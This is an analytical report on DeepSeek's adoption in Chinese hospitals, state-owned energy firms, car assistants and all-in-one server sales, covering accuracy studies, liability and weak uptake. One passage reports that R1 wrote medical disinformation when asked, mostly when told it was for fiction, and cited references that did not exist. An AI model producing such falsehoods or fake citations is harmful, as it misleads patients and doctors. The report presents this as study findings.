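Completely wrong answers were rare, and no model gave more than three. In one, a model diagnosed an ectopic pregnancy in a patient who had had a missed miscarriage. Most of the other imperfect answers were partly right. Across all the models, about half of these partly right answers left out a condition, such as a patient's high blood pressure alongside acute heart failure. About a third claimed more than the evidence supported, such as by naming a specific type of ovarian tumour when the notes showed only that it was benign. An omission is probably harder for a busy doctor to notice than an error, because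 everything the model wrote is true.

R1 did better at working with existing records, which is closer to the task of writing notes. It answered 97.7% of questions correctly when it only had to extract a fact from a discharge summary, such as the reason for admission. It got 85% right when it had to draw a conclusion, such as whether a patient needed urgent treatment, and 83.5% when it had to summarise, for instance by putting the course of an illness in order. With about one summary answer in six wrong, a doctor would still need to check a drafted summary against the file.

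The team also asked each model to write medical disinformation, such as a statement that smoking is good for health. R1 complied in 12 of 50 cases when asked directly, complied in another 37 when told that the text was for fiction, and refused in the remaining case. Hospital staff have little reason to make such requests, so this matters more for a chatbot that patients can use. The models also had to support their false statements with references, and 56% of those references did not exist. That rate is probably higher than for ordinary medical questions, since few real studies support false claims.

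The study is good evidence about R1 but weaker evidence about the hospitals' systems. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service and translated the records into English. A hospital's copy would process Chinese text and might be able to search local guidelines, which could improve its answers, but a distilled copy might do worse. The team also excluded cases in which the diagnosis depended on viewing a scan or on later laboratory results, although doctors on a ward have to diagnose those patients too.

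The team finished questioning the models on 12 March 2025, and the paper appeared twenty months later, in November 2026. By then DeepSeek had released several newer models. Hospitals waiting for a published trial of the system they were running would have had an outdated system by the time the results appeared.

### "Too fast, too soon"

The most prominent criticism was a 2025 commentary by Zeng, Qin, Sheng and Wong in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. Its title asked whether China's hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". Wong Tien Yin is an eye specialist and the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical schools in Beijing. The Star called the commentary a rare voice of caution in China.

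Zeng and his co-authors started with R1's hallucinations. A doctor who has come to trust the model may act on an invented answer and choose the wrong diagnosis or treatment, while one who doesn't trust it has to check its output, sometimes when there is little time.

They also criticised private deployment because it makes each hospital responsible for its own security, and many lack the systems and staff for that. Outside hospitals, they worried about people with complex illnesses and poor access to doctors, who can now get medical advice on their phones that nobody checks. They wrote that weak primary care and widespread smartphones had created a "perfect storm".

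Wong considers AI in medicine essential for China, but he told The Wire China that nobody had clearly defined how to train, evaluate, test and monitor a model for healthcare. His greatest fear was that accidents would make people lose trust in these models and set back their use by years, perhaps a decade. That is a reason to adopt them more slowly, even for people who mainly want the benefits.

The usual reply is that the model only assists a doctor, who makes the decision. Bruce Liu, a partner at the consultancy Simon-Kucher in Beijing, described this as the current consensus in the same article, though he was not answering the commentary directly. He expected AI to improve efficiency or offer a second opinion, but not to prescribe or take responsibility for clinical decisions. Chinese rules also leave the decision to doctors. Shanghai's plan for medical AI requires physicians to verify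 a model's diagnostic advice before they use it, according to Chen and Zhang, and Hunan province forbids AI from generating prescriptions automatically.

There is some evidence that DeepSeek's suggestions help physicians. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), seven junior physicians diagnosed a set of cases alone and then reviewed them with DeepSeek's suggestions. Five senior experts, who did not know whose reports they were reading, scored the second set of reports 0.836 points higher on average, and the gain was similar for each physician. But the physicians were seeing the same cases again, so part of the gain may come from a second look. They also knew they were taking part in a test, and may have read the suggestions more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift.

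Giving a doctor the last word is a safeguard only if the doctor checks the model's drafts, just as Futian's safeguard depends on officials checking the drafts they approve. Zeng and his co-authors worried that doctors would not. A hospital could address this worry by recording how often its doctors change the drafts and how long they spend on them, but Jiang and colleagues found nothing so specific in any hospital's disclosures.

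A stronger argument for speed is that many patients now get poor care, and an imperfect model might be an improvement for them. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, cited by The Wire China, as few as a fifth of village clinicians could correctly diagnose unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition. In another study, in the small city of Luohe, Baidu's Ernie Bot correctly diagnosed asthma and unstable angina 77% of the time, compared with 25% for local physicians. Both Ernie Bot and the physicians ordered unnecessary tests and prescribed unsuitable medicines at high rates.

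However, the hospitals that adopted R1 earliest and most often were the country's best, where it had to improve on highly trained doctors. Winnie Yip, a professor of health policy at Harvard, expected AI to spread less widely in places that already have qualified physicians, because those physicians may see it as a threat. The case for adopting AI quickly is strongest in village clinics and does little to justify skipping tests at a leading hospital in Shanghai.

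### Installed, but seldom used for notes

The best available measure of how much hospital staff use DeepSeek is a survey by Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) of 571 medical professionals from 102 institutions, covering every province-level region of mainland China. Their paper, *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, was accepted by a medical journal in November 2026. In the survey, 43.3% said their institution had installed DeepSeek. The share was 47.6% in the east, 29.3% in the centre and 23.1% in the west.

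Yet 80.4% of the respondents had never used DeepSeek to help write clinical notes. (The abstract gives this as 450 of 571, which would be 78.8%. The 450 is probably a misprint for 459, the number left after subtracting the 112 active users it reports.) About half of the 112 active users used it for notes on a patient's progress, and about half for medical histories.

About 247 respondents worked at hospitals that had installed DeepSeek. Even if all 112 respondents who had used it for notes were among them, more than half of the staff with access had never done so. The share may be higher, because some of the 112 could have used the public app at hospitals that had not installed DeepSeek.

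The survey has two main weaknesses. Liu and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and online platforms for clinicians, so they may be more interested in technology than most, which would make actual use even lower. The question about notes also misses other uses, such as a doctor asking the model about a rare disease or a patient booking an appointment with it. The figures are therefore strong evidence against routine use for paperwork, which was a stated purpose of half the installations at leading hospitals, but they leave the model's use in diagnosis unclear.

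About 74% of respondents thought the model was valuable for training young doctors, while 52.5% had ethical concerns. Many seem to have considered it a good study aid but had not made it part of their work.

Another survey appears to show much wider use, but there is a serious problem with how it describes DeepSeek. *Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Surgery*, by Xie, Dai and colleagues, reports that 70.3% of surgical staff used DeepSeek occasionally, based on 424 valid responses from tertiary hospitals in 18 provinces in February and March 2025. The paper describes the system as "version 3.2", a platform designed for surgical decisions that the hospitals had already installed. DeepSeek released nothing called V3.2 until the autumn of 2025, and its V3 and R1 are general-purpose models not designed for surgery.

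It is therefore unclear which program the respondents meant. The most common uses were teaching and research (43.2%) and "other life services" (35.6%), which sound more like uses of the public chatbot than of a tool for planning operations. Of the respondents, 94.8% had received no training and 58.5% feared over-reliance. These answers may well be genuine, but they can't show that surgeons were using an installed clinical system.

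Hospitals' use of AI had still not widened by the following spring. In China Daily's *Digitized medical services scale up, but real-world performance remains uneven* (May 2026), experts said hospitals were highly selective about where and how they used AI. Some benefits may come from narrow tasks. A hospital in Xuzhou told The Wire China that using robots to phone patients after treatment had cut seven hours of staff work to ten minutes. Chen and Miao's claim of a 40-fold gain in follow-up efficiency may refer to the same case. Neither figure shows whether the calls identified the patients who were getting worse.

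### Who is liable for an error

Wang and Zhou explain how Chinese law would treat an injury that a model contributed to. Suppose a scan report mentions a suspicious nodule in a patient's lung. The hospital's copy of R1 omits the nodule from its draft of the discharge summary, and the doctor signs the draft without rereading the report. A year later the patient learns that the nodule was cancer.

The patient would most likely sue the hospital for faulty treatment. Under China's Civil Code, they would have to show that the hospital or its staff were at fault and that the fault harmed them. Wang and Zhou argue that the court should ask what a reasonable doctor would have done in the same situation. A reasonable doctor would probably have read the scan report, so the hospital would have to pay. It could recover the money from the doctor only if the doctor had acted intentionally or with gross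 negligence.

The hospital could also be at fault, for instance if it had failed to train its staff or maintain the system.

Alternatively, the patient could argue that the software was a defective medical product. They would then have to prove a defect, but not carelessness. It is uncertain whether the law on medical products covers R1. Chinese rules treat AI software as a medical device if it processes data from medical equipment, such as scans or heart traces, for a medical purpose. Software that handles only text, including the written conclusions of a scan report, generally falls outside the definition. R1 read only text in this example, so it would probably not count as a medical device.

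Wang and Zhou think a product with DeepSeek built in should come under the rules for medical devices if it processes medical data and doctors mainly rely on its recommendations. When a hospital runs DeepSeek on its own servers, they expect the hospital and its doctors to be liable in most cases, because DeepSeek published the model for general use and the hospital chose to apply it to patients. The company that installed the system could be liable if the system's design was defective, but the patient would need technical evidence of the defect.

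Wang and Zhou argue that a doctor can be negligent either for accepting the model's bad advice without checking it or for ignoring a sound new treatment it suggests and keeping to the old one for safety. They would protect a doctor whose choice turned out to be wrong if a considerable number of respected colleagues would support it. This would give doctors some freedom to disagree with the model, though a cautious doctor might still find it easier not to use it.

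In a paper published in November 2025, Wang and Zhou reported finding no case about harm from medical AI software in China's public database of judgments. They traced widely shared stories about such cases to rumour. One was about a patient in Shanghai who nearly died after an "AI doctor" misdiagnosed pneumonia. Another described a hearing at a Beijing court on 13 March 2025, where a family claimed 3 million yuan (about $400,000). In that story, the hospital used AI reports for 80% of first diagnoses, and doctors reviewed each for less than two minutes on average. Wang and Zhou use this invented case as a hypothetical to explain the law, so its figures are not evidence of how any real hospital works.

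The absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that the model did no harm. Most installations were less than a year old, and a malpractice claim can take longer than that to reach a judgment. Patients may also not know a model was involved. In the lung nodule example, the file would show an incomplete summary signed by a doctor, and the claim would look like any other unless the hospital had kept the model's draft.

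## State firms and carmakers

China's large state-owned companies installed DeepSeek's models in the same weeks as hospitals did, and carmakers announced that they were adding the models to their cars. These companies run power stations and pipelines or build vehicles, so a wrong output in a critical system could injure people or cut off electricity. In early 2025, though, they mostly used DeepSeek for office work and conversation, and were still planning the more dangerous uses.

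### DeepSeek alongside the firms' own models

By 26 February 2025, six large energy and chemicals firms owned by the national government, known as central state-owned enterprises, had completed private deployments of DeepSeek, according to Li Jiaying (2025), in *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models*. They were the oil companies Sinopec, PetroChina and CNOOC, the chemicals group Sinochem, the coal and power group CHN Energy, and China Southern Power Grid. Li Jiaying writes that they deployed DeepSeek "into their proprietary large language models".

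That wording is confusing, because a company can't simply put one language model inside another. It can combine them in several ways:

- It can offer both in one program and let staff choose. China General Nuclear Power Group does this, according to Global Times' *China's central SOEs forge ahead 'AI+' transformation* (2025).
- It can add DeepSeek as a setting. PetroChina's parent company gave its Kunlun model a "deep thinking" mode this way, according to Data Thinking Notes, in *How China’s State‑Owned Giants Are Accelerating AI with DeepSeek*, a blog article.
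- It can let other software send requests to DeepSeek. The same article reports that CNOOC opened R1 to its business-management system and its online store.
- It can train its own model on R1's answers, as DeepSeek did when it made the distilled versions.

Only the last of these changes the firm's own model, so a firm with a capable computing team could finish any of the others in days.

On 15 February, Huaneng, one of the five big state power generators, installed DeepSeek's V3, R1 and a distilled version with 70 billion parameters, all on Chinese hardware, according to 能源电力说's *五大发电集团接入DeepSeek* (2025) ("Five big power groups connect to DeepSeek"). It planned to use the large models for difficult questions and the small one for busy periods. Staff use them through an assistant that answers questions about company rules, drafts and proofreads documents, and explains files.

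A private deployment could run outside the firm's own premises. China Construction Technology, a state-owned building-design group, used graphics processors and dedicated storage from Tianyi Cloud, China Telecom's cloud business. Tianyi Cloud calls this a private deployment of the full-size model, but the group's data security depends partly on China Telecom. MNI (2025) reported that other state firms were buying machines with DeepSeek already stored on them.

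### The claim that 45% had installed it

A Data Thinking Notes article reports that 45% of central enterprises had completed a DeepSeek deployment by 21 February 2025. It credits the figure to iFenxi, a Chinese consultancy, but does not list the firms or define a deployment. The figure is unverified because no iFenxi publication with the underlying count has been found. The article also contains at least one mistake, crediting Huaneng's assistant to a company called "China National Power".

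There are about 100 central enterprises, so 45% would be about 45 of them. State media reported far fewer at about the same time. Global Times cited a count of "more than 20" on 24 February, and Asia Times relayed "at least 20" from the news agency Xinhua. Global Times called its count incomplete, so the true number could be higher, but this doesn't establish the 45% figure.

The number of adopters also depends on whether an installation in one part of a company counts. According to the article on the five power generators, Huaneng installed DeepSeek for the whole group. The installations at CHN Energy, State Power Investment and Datang belonged respectively to Longyuan, a renewable-energy subsidiary, a research institute and a digital-technology subsidiary. At Huadian, an automation subsidiary had connected DeepSeek to a software platform it had developed. All five groups are adopters if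 any installation counts, but only Huaneng is if the installation has to be group-wide.

The three state telecoms operators began by offering DeepSeek through their cloud services. This shows that they were selling it, but not how much their own staff used it.

### Sinopec's seismic software

Sinopec was more specific than most about its plans. According to Li Jiaying, it planned to use DeepSeek's programming ability to improve seismic data processing, reservoir development, chemical research and customer service. In a seismic survey, a crew sends sound waves into the ground and records the echoes. Software turns the recordings into a picture of the rock layers, which geologists use to decide where to drill.

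R1 can't read the echoes itself, but it can help a programmer improve the software that does. The work might go like this:

1. A programmer gives R1 a slow part of the program and asks for a version that runs faster on graphics processors.
2. R1 writes the new code.
3. The programmer runs the old and new versions on the same recordings and compares the pictures.
4. If they match, the new version goes into use.

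R1's middling score at repairing software suggests that a good deal of its work would fail the third step. That would waste only some of the programmer's time. Code that passes the comparison but distorts the picture of an unusual rock formation would be a more serious error, because the company might then drill in the wrong place.

Building a model that works directly on the echoes is a separate and harder project. BGP, the survey company of PetroChina's parent, was developing one with Huawei. According to Huawei (2025), which has an interest in the product, the team had tested the method on two-dimensional field data and small three-dimensional models, and still planned to try it on two or three production projects.

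Sinopec kept using DeepSeek's models. When DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, Sinopec's engineers installed the smaller V4-Flash on the company's own servers the same day and connected it to the Great Wall platform, which gives staff access to AI models. Seetao's *Sinopec deploys DeepSeeker V4 to compete for freshness* (2026) reports that they loaded and tested the model within hours and then opened it to the whole group. ChemXplore's *Sinopec Deploys DeepSeek‑V4 Privately* gives the same basic account. Neither article mentions seismic software or the number of people using the platform. Seetao describes drilling design, warnings of equipment failure and research on new materials as future uses.

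*AI将成为石油工程现场“决策者”* ("AI will become the 'decision-maker' on oil-engineering sites"), by Wang, Ding and Li, describes a Sinopec system that monitored 28 kinds of oilfield equipment, using sensors that measured sound, vibration and temperature. A drilling captain scanned an electronic tag on an air compressor to see how it was running and what to inspect. The system already in use did not depend on DeepSeek, but an engineer hoped that DeepSeek would one day use the sensor readings to predict when a machine would fail.

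### Gains in the office and caution in operations

PipeChina, which runs oil and gas pipelines, claimed a benefit closer to its main business. A manager at its digital subsidiary told state television that "DeepSeek and other large language models" let control centres prepare production plans in minutes instead of four hours, and could improve accuracy by 10%. He also said DeepSeek could cut the time needed to simulate building an underground salt cavern for gas storage from tens of days to one hour.

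A language model could draft a plan or write code for a simulation, but it would need other software to calculate how the salt dissolves. PipeChina had also launched its own AI model with Huawei's cloud service two months earlier. The manager did not separate DeepSeek's effect from the rest, so his figures are weak evidence of what R1 contributed.

Southern Power Grid's experience shows why some industrial work needs more than a general model. The company used drones to take more than 10,000 pictures of split pins, small metal fasteners on its transmission poles. One of its AI experts said in June 2024 that the model still could not identify the damaged pins. Engineers had to visit the sites to collect examples, and found that a pin could be damaged in about 500 ways. The finished system saved about 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year, according to Asia Times. R1 handles only text, so the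 engineers would still have had to do this work.

*The AI+ Era in the Energy Sector is Underway* (Luo and Fan, 2025) reported that energy and resource companies had deployed at least 66 large models in more than 500 applications by June 2025. The magazine's summary of the article says companies are cautious about using AI on a large scale or in their core business, because they need high reliability and can't see how a large model reaches its answers. It forecasts that affordable, widespread use will take about five years. One of the clearer gains was at CHN Energy, where the finance department cut the time needed to fill in an expense form from 20 minutes to 30 seconds.

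The firms also differed in how prepared they were. In a 2022 survey cited by Trivium China, only 4.5% of executives at state-owned enterprises said their firm's digital transformation was meeting expectations, and 60% said it was at an early stage. Trivium China expected DeepSeek to help mainly the firms that already had strong digital teams. Sinopec's same-day installation fits that prediction, since the company had its own servers and a platform ready.

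### What the regulator asked for

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees companies owned by the central government, held a meeting about AI on 19 February 2025. It told the companies to make AI a priority in their plans for 2026 to 2030 and to spend more on it. It wanted them to concentrate on three kinds of use: those of strategic importance, such as energy networks; those that make or save money, such as controlling financial risk; and those that affect people's daily lives.

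Press reports of the meeting mention no order to install DeepSeek, and Sinochem and Huaneng had already announced that they had installed it. The regulator also wanted firms to master core technologies and produce original inventions, which downloading another company's model does not achieve. But executives had received a strong hint of official approval two days before the meeting, when President Xi Jinping met a group of business leaders that included DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

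In March the regulator promised to guide firms to invest more in AI, according to Trivium China's *SOEs double down on AI* (2025). In August it published a first list of 40 valuable uses, according to Economic Daily's *From “Bonsai-Style” Pilots to “Rainforest-Scale” Applications* (2025). By January 2026 it had counted more than 1,000 applications in central enterprises, according to Zhong's *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (2026). That total covers every kind of AI, including robots, so it doesn't measure how widely DeepSeek spread.

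At its next annual meeting on AI, in February 2026, the regulator asked for applications that are adaptable, reliable and suited to a firm's main business (Ren, 2026, *AI sector urged to better serve overall development*). This demanded more than installing a model, though the regulator still wanted large-scale use.

### Twenty car companies in eleven days

On 6 February 2025, Geely became the first carmaker to announce that it was using R1, according to CarNewsChina (2025). Li Fusheng (2025) reported in *Carmakers signing up to use DeepSeek AI* that at least 20 car companies had integrated DeepSeek or planned to by 17 February. The carmakers were competing to offer the best digital cabin, and a well-known model gave them something new to advertise.

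Carmakers often announced DeepSeek integration before it reached their cars. Dongfeng said it had "fully integrated" DeepSeek across the passenger brands it wholly owns, but Gasgoo's *Dongfeng Motor's entire wholly-owned passenger vehicle lineup integrated with DeepSeek* (2025) reports that those brands would adopt it "soon". Dongfeng's Voyah brand was more specific, promising owners of one electric model a DeepSeek software update from 14 February, which TechNode (2025) called the first for a production car.

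Great Wall confirmed to Reuters that it had integrated DeepSeek (*Amid DeepSeek frenzy, Chinese companies detail use of AI*). BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, followed a day after the first press report about Great Wall, according to Yicai Global's *China's BYD to Equip Its New God's Eye Self-Driving System on All Its NEV Models*. SAIC adopted DeepSeek through several brands and joint ventures, including SAIC Volkswagen, which integrated the model into its smart cockpit (S&P Global, *SAIC Volkswagen integrates DeepSeek AI model into smart cockpit*, 2025).

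| Company | February 2025 | Where DeepSeek was to go | Timing for drivers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geely | 6–7 | Its Xingrui model; the Eva assistant in Zeekr cars | "Soon" for Zeekr | TechNode |
| Dongfeng | 7–8 | Assistants in Voyah, MHERO and other brands | Voyah Courage from 14 February; MHERO 917 by April | TechNode, Gasgoo |
| SAIC's Baojun and IM Motors brands | 8 | Cabin software | Reported as already integrated | Gasgoo |
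| Great Wall | 9 | "Coffee Intelligence", its connected-car system | Reported as already integrated | Reuters |
| BYD | 10 | Xuanji, the computing system for its cars | With the upgrade to Xuanji | Yicai Global |
| SAIC Volkswagen | 17 | The cabin of the Teramont Pro | With the new model | S&P Global |

Voyah's Courage is the best evidence that DeepSeek reached drivers within the month, because the brand named the car and the date. Li Fusheng described the Courage and another Voyah model, the Dream, as the first production cars with DeepSeek. None of these reports specifies how many cars received the update or how often drivers spoke to the assistant.

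### How a car assistant divides the work

The full-size R1 is far too large for a car's computer, so it has to run in a data centre. Voyah's assistant reaches it through the cloud. But a car can lose its connection in a tunnel, and a driver shouldn't have to wait for a reasoning model to close a window. A small model in the car can handle such requests. ArenaEV describes a similar combination of AI in the car and in the cloud at BYD.

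Suppose a driver says, "I'm cold, and what should we see in Luoyang?" An assistant of this kind would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. Speech-recognition software turns the words into text.
2. The small model in the car separates the command from the question.
3. For the command, it picks one of the functions that the car's software offers and fills in the details, such as a cabin temperature of 24 degrees. Engineers call this function calling.
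4. The car's ordinary software checks whether it may carry out that function at that moment, and then raises the temperature.
5. The question about Luoyang goes to the large model in the cloud. Its answer comes back as text, and the car reads it aloud.

Geely also planned to train its small models on R1's output so that they could interpret vague commands and choose among about 2,000 functions, according to Monika in *Geely announces deep integration of in-house developed Xingrui, DeepSeek R1 AI large models*. R1 would then affect how the car interprets "I'm cold" even when the car is offline.

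### The assistant did not drive the car

Some reports gave the impression that DeepSeek was driving BYD's cars. Fortune (2025) wrote that BYD was putting DeepSeek into its "intelligent driving software". R&D World went further and claimed that R1 could help a car anticipate lane changes and assess risks in a split second.

The confusion probably arose because BYD announced God's Eye, its driver-assistance system, on the same day as Xuanji, the wider computing system that supports it. BYD connected DeepSeek to Xuanji. According to Yicai Global, God's Eye uses BYD's own driving chips and algorithms, with computing platforms from suppliers such as Nvidia.

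R1 is also badly suited to driving, because it can't read camera images and often reasons for several seconds before it answers. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels almost 28 metres every second. A carmaker could still use a large model during development, for example to help write or test driving software, without letting it control the car.

Carmakers hoped to use AI for more than conversation. Dongfeng claimed that DeepSeek would improve its vehicles' "decision-making and planning", and Motor1 reported that Geely wanted AI to play a larger part in how its cars behave. Neither company described R1 steering or braking. In July 2026 China's industry ministry told carmakers to assess the safety of their driving-assistance functions and not to exaggerate what their products could do, according to the National Bureau of Statistics (2026).

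### The cost of an error and the ease of replacement

In most of the uses that companies had installed, a mistake would do little harm. A Huaneng employee can correct a badly drafted letter, and a wrong fact about Luoyang matters little to a driver. The risk rises when the output triggers an action. If a driver asks the assistant to turn off the light and it turns off the headlights instead of the reading lamp, the car could crash within seconds. Nobody has time to review that command, so the fourth step has to block it. A list of functions that the assistant may never use while the car is moving would improve safety here more than a better language model would.

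State firms usually have more time to check the model's output, but one error can affect more people. Huaneng was working on connecting its assistant to temperature controls in power production so that it could suggest settings based on past data. Engineers can check a suggestion against the instruments before acting on it, but one who has stopped checking could damage equipment that supplies electricity to a city. Huaneng also wanted to use the model to compare bids for contracts and assess whether the same author had written them. An honest supplier could lose work because of a false match.

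Both kinds of company can replace the model fairly easily. Sinopec's staff use the model through a platform, so its engineers could add V4-Flash without rebuilding the programs that people use. A carmaker can change the model in the cloud without altering the car. SAIC Volkswagen combined DeepSeek with Baidu's Ernie Bot, and IM Motors used it alongside models from ByteDance and Alibaba. Baidu planned to add DeepSeek to the cabin software it supplies for new Cadillacs and Buicks, according to another S&P Global note (2025), so a supplier could replace the model for those cars. The small models inside cars are harder to replace, because the carmaker has to retrain them, test them against the car's functions and send out an update.

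When a model is easy to replace, a mistake is easier to undo, but what people learned about the old model may no longer apply. An engineer who knows which kinds of code R1 gets wrong can't assume that V4-Flash fails on the same ones. Sinopec tested whether the new model ran properly and how it performed under load. The reports don't mention a test of its answers on the company's own work, which would have been hard to do thoroughly in a few hours.

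Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a carmaker still uses DeepSeek. In February 2026 BYD launched God's Eye 5.0, built on Xuanji, and the Internet Info Agency (2026) credited it with "advanced large-model technology" without naming a model. BYD may have kept DeepSeek for its voice assistant, replaced it or added other models, and drivers might not notice the difference.

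## How the machines were bought, and why sales cooled

In early 2025, government offices, hospitals and state firms in China often got DeepSeek by buying an all-in-one machine (*yitiji*), a server with a large model already installed. In February and March the makers could hardly keep up with demand. By July they had almost no returning customers, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, concluded that China's adoption of DeepSeek was "shallow, narrow, and slow". Sales measure adoption only indirectly, though, because an office can also use DeepSeek on a server owned by the city.

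### What the box contained

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, published a report on these machines in October 2025, *大模型一体机应用研究报告* ("Research report on applications of large-model all-in-one machines"). It describes four layers:

- The hardware is a server with AI chips, fast disks and network connections.
- System software shares the chips among users and includes tools for preparing data and running models.
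- The machine holds one or more models. Of the sellers CAICT surveyed, 89.4% installed open-weight models, and the rest used only closed ones.
- Applications let staff do something with the model, such as draft an official document or search the organisation's files.

About a third of the sellers offered only machines that run a finished model. Another 17% offered only machines that can also train a model on the buyer's data, and the rest offered both kinds. CAICT's percentages are consistent with a sample of 47 sellers. It found that 74.5% of sellers offered a machine for government work, but that figure doesn't measure how many governments bought one.

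CAICT counted nearly 100 sellers, including server makers, cloud companies and AI start-ups. Liang reported in *China's AI appliance chaos* (May 2025) that the most expensive DeepSeek machines cost 100 times as much as the cheapest, with the price depending on whether a machine ran the full-size model or a distilled one. Huanqiu's *AI一体机市场“狂飙”* (2025) reported that Lenovo's machines started at 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) and that the company had shipped more than 1,000.

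At the other end of the market, a leading maker raised the price of a machine with Nvidia's H20 chips from 1.3 million yuan (about $180,000) to around 1.5 million in two months, but only 10% to 20% of sales in April were at the higher price. Zhao (2025) reported these figures in *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine*, an investigation for the Chinese technology site Leiphone that Ding translated.

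### Why buyers wanted their own machine

DeepSeek's online service was far cheaper. At its launch price of $2.19 per million output tokens, $180,000 would have bought about 82 billion tokens, enough for 1,000 employees to generate 10,000 tokens each every working day for about 33 years. Pasting in long documents would use up the money sooner, but probably not within the few years a server lasts.

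Buyers paid mainly for the control over data that a private deployment gives. According to CAICT, government bodies usually require machines that are physically separate from outside networks, and many also want Chinese chips and software. A server in the building makes it easier to show an inspector where the data went, though China's data security and privacy laws don't require anyone to buy an all-in-one machine.

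All-in-one machines were also convenient, because the maker had already chosen the chips, checked that they worked with the software and tuned the model to run well on them. Buyers who assemble their own systems have to do this themselves. In *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, the issue of his ChinAI newsletter that introduced the translation, Ding adds that Chinese customers are not used to paying for software, partly because piracy was common in the 2000s. A server, by contrast, is a physical product that purchasing departments know how to buy.

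This helped established server makers. Large state firms and banks often buy hardware only from suppliers on an approved list, and companies such as H3C and Inspur's subsidiary IEIT Systems had sold to them for years. Zhao found that these relationships mattered more than technology. Even the leading makers sold their accompanying software with only 10% to 20% of machines.

CAICT also acknowledged drawbacks. The buyer pays for the machine up front, then for electricity, changes to the machine room and specialist staff. The machine slows down when many people send requests at once. CAICT therefore recommends it for organisations with strict privacy needs, a steady workload, enough money and technical support. Many of the customers who most want a machine that works as soon as they plug it in lack that technical support.

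### Why a full-size model serves fewer people

The full-size R1 uses roughly one byte of memory per parameter, and the distilled versions use two. The table compares them on a server with eight 96-gigabyte H20 chips, which have 768 gigabytes of memory in total.

| Version | Memory for the parameters | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size, 671 billion parameters | 671 GB | 97 GB |
| Distilled, 70 billion | 140 GB | 628 GB |
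| Distilled, 32 billion | 64 GB | 704 GB |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 14 GB | 754 GB |

The server needs the leftover memory for conversations. While the model writes an answer, it keeps a record of every token so far, including any document the user pasted in and the model's own intermediate steps. For R1, this record takes about 70 kilobytes per token. A conversation about a long report might run to 30,000 tokens, or 2.1 gigabytes, so the full-size model has room for at most 46 such conversations at once. The real limit is lower because other software also needs memory, and users beyond that limit have to wait.

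The 32-billion-parameter version keeps a larger record, about 260 kilobytes per token or 7.8 gigabytes for the same conversation, but it still has room for about 90 of these long conversations. It can also run on a much cheaper machine with a single H20, which has room for only four.

A server that can handle 46 conversations at once can serve many more than 46 people, because most staff aren't waiting for an answer at any given moment and short questions need far less memory. But if one in a hundred of the 20,000 officials with access in Longgang asked about a long report at the same time, the district would need five of these servers. Sellers told Zhao that the machines in large hospitals might not support enough simultaneous users. They also found that a machine with the 70-billion-parameter version could manage a small demonstration of document search or an AI agent, but struggled to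 run either reliably.

### Four months from shortage to slump

In the first weeks, machines with H20 chips were so scarce that customers bought from whoever had stock. IEIT's revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was 165% higher than a year earlier, which Zhao attributes mainly to servers. Some makers still sold at least 1,000 machines of various kinds in May.

But enquiries from new customers had already been falling since April, from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Typical budgets shrank from tens of millions of yuan to millions, and then to hundreds of thousands. In July, buyers often had 200,000 to 400,000 yuan to spend and wanted one or two machines with a model of 70 billion parameters or fewer. Most of the remaining demand came from universities, local companies and the governments of smaller cities.

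Almost no buyers ordered more machines. Zhao asked many people in the industry about repeat orders and found only one leading maker that had received any, from a research institute that bought two more.

Some early buyers apparently wanted a machine mainly to say they had one. According to Zhao, state firms, governments and financial institutions were trying to complete a deployment task without working out what they would get for their money. Some investment funds spent hundreds of thousands of yuan on a machine with a 70-billion-parameter model just to try it. One state firm in Guangdong issued a tender of nearly 30 pages for a 400,000-yuan machine, but the table of what it wanted to buy had six lines and did not mention the type of chip. An industry insider took this as a sign that nobody at the firm had ever used such a machine.

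The sellers also exaggerated. In the spring they often announced that an application had "completed adaptation" to their machine, meaning that the two worked together. Many companies did the engineering only after the announcement, once a customer had chosen the application. Research institutions found that the work typically came about a month after the announcement.

Even an honest installation took time. A salesman whom Zhao calls Yang Fei said he had at first needed more than a month to test whether a machine ran reliably at a customer's site, but by July needed one or two weeks.

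One server dealer sold 20 or 30 machines in the first half of the year and saw only one in real use. The buyer, a foreign-trade company with hundreds of shops, ran its own model on an H20 machine to answer customers' questions. An employee who used to manage one or two shops could now manage four or five, and the company expected to recover the cost of the hardware and training within the following year. It had chosen a repetitive task and could measure the labour it saved. A government office that buys a machine for general questions and drafting would find its savings much harder to calculate.

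CAICT was more optimistic than the sellers Zhao interviewed. Its report cites a forecast by the broker Zheshang Securities that customers would need 150,000 machines in 2025 and 720,000 in 2027, when the market would exceed 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion). Reaching the 2025 figure would take about a dozen makers each selling 1,000 machines a month. The 2027 forecast implies an average price of about 700,000 yuan, well above the budgets Zhao reported. CAICT thanks Huawei, H3C, Inspur and Baidu, which all sell these machines, for supporting the report. The report gives no count of actual sales.

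### "Shallow, narrow, and slow"

Ding thought that reports of fast adoption had ignored how offices put a model to use. In his newsletter he gives three reasons the boom faded: press releases came before the engineering, organisations found it hard to connect the model to their own data, and the first buyers did not consider whether the machine would pay for itself.

Zhao's findings support his description of adoption as shallow, narrow and slow. It was shallow if buyers bought the server without the software that would have connected it to their work. It was narrow because the main uses were searching documents, answering questions and office writing. It was slow because a useful system needed weeks of testing, staff training and often several models. Huang Zhong, the pseudonym of a manager who had worked with these machines for two years, said DeepSeek might take five minutes to process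 a simple command.

The lack of repeat orders is probably Ding's best evidence. A machine running the full-size model can handle only a few dozen long conversations at once, so heavy use in a large organisation would soon have caused queues and given it a reason to buy a second machine. Hardly any organisations bought one, which low use would explain. Low use would also fit the survey in which most clinicians had never used DeepSeek for notes.

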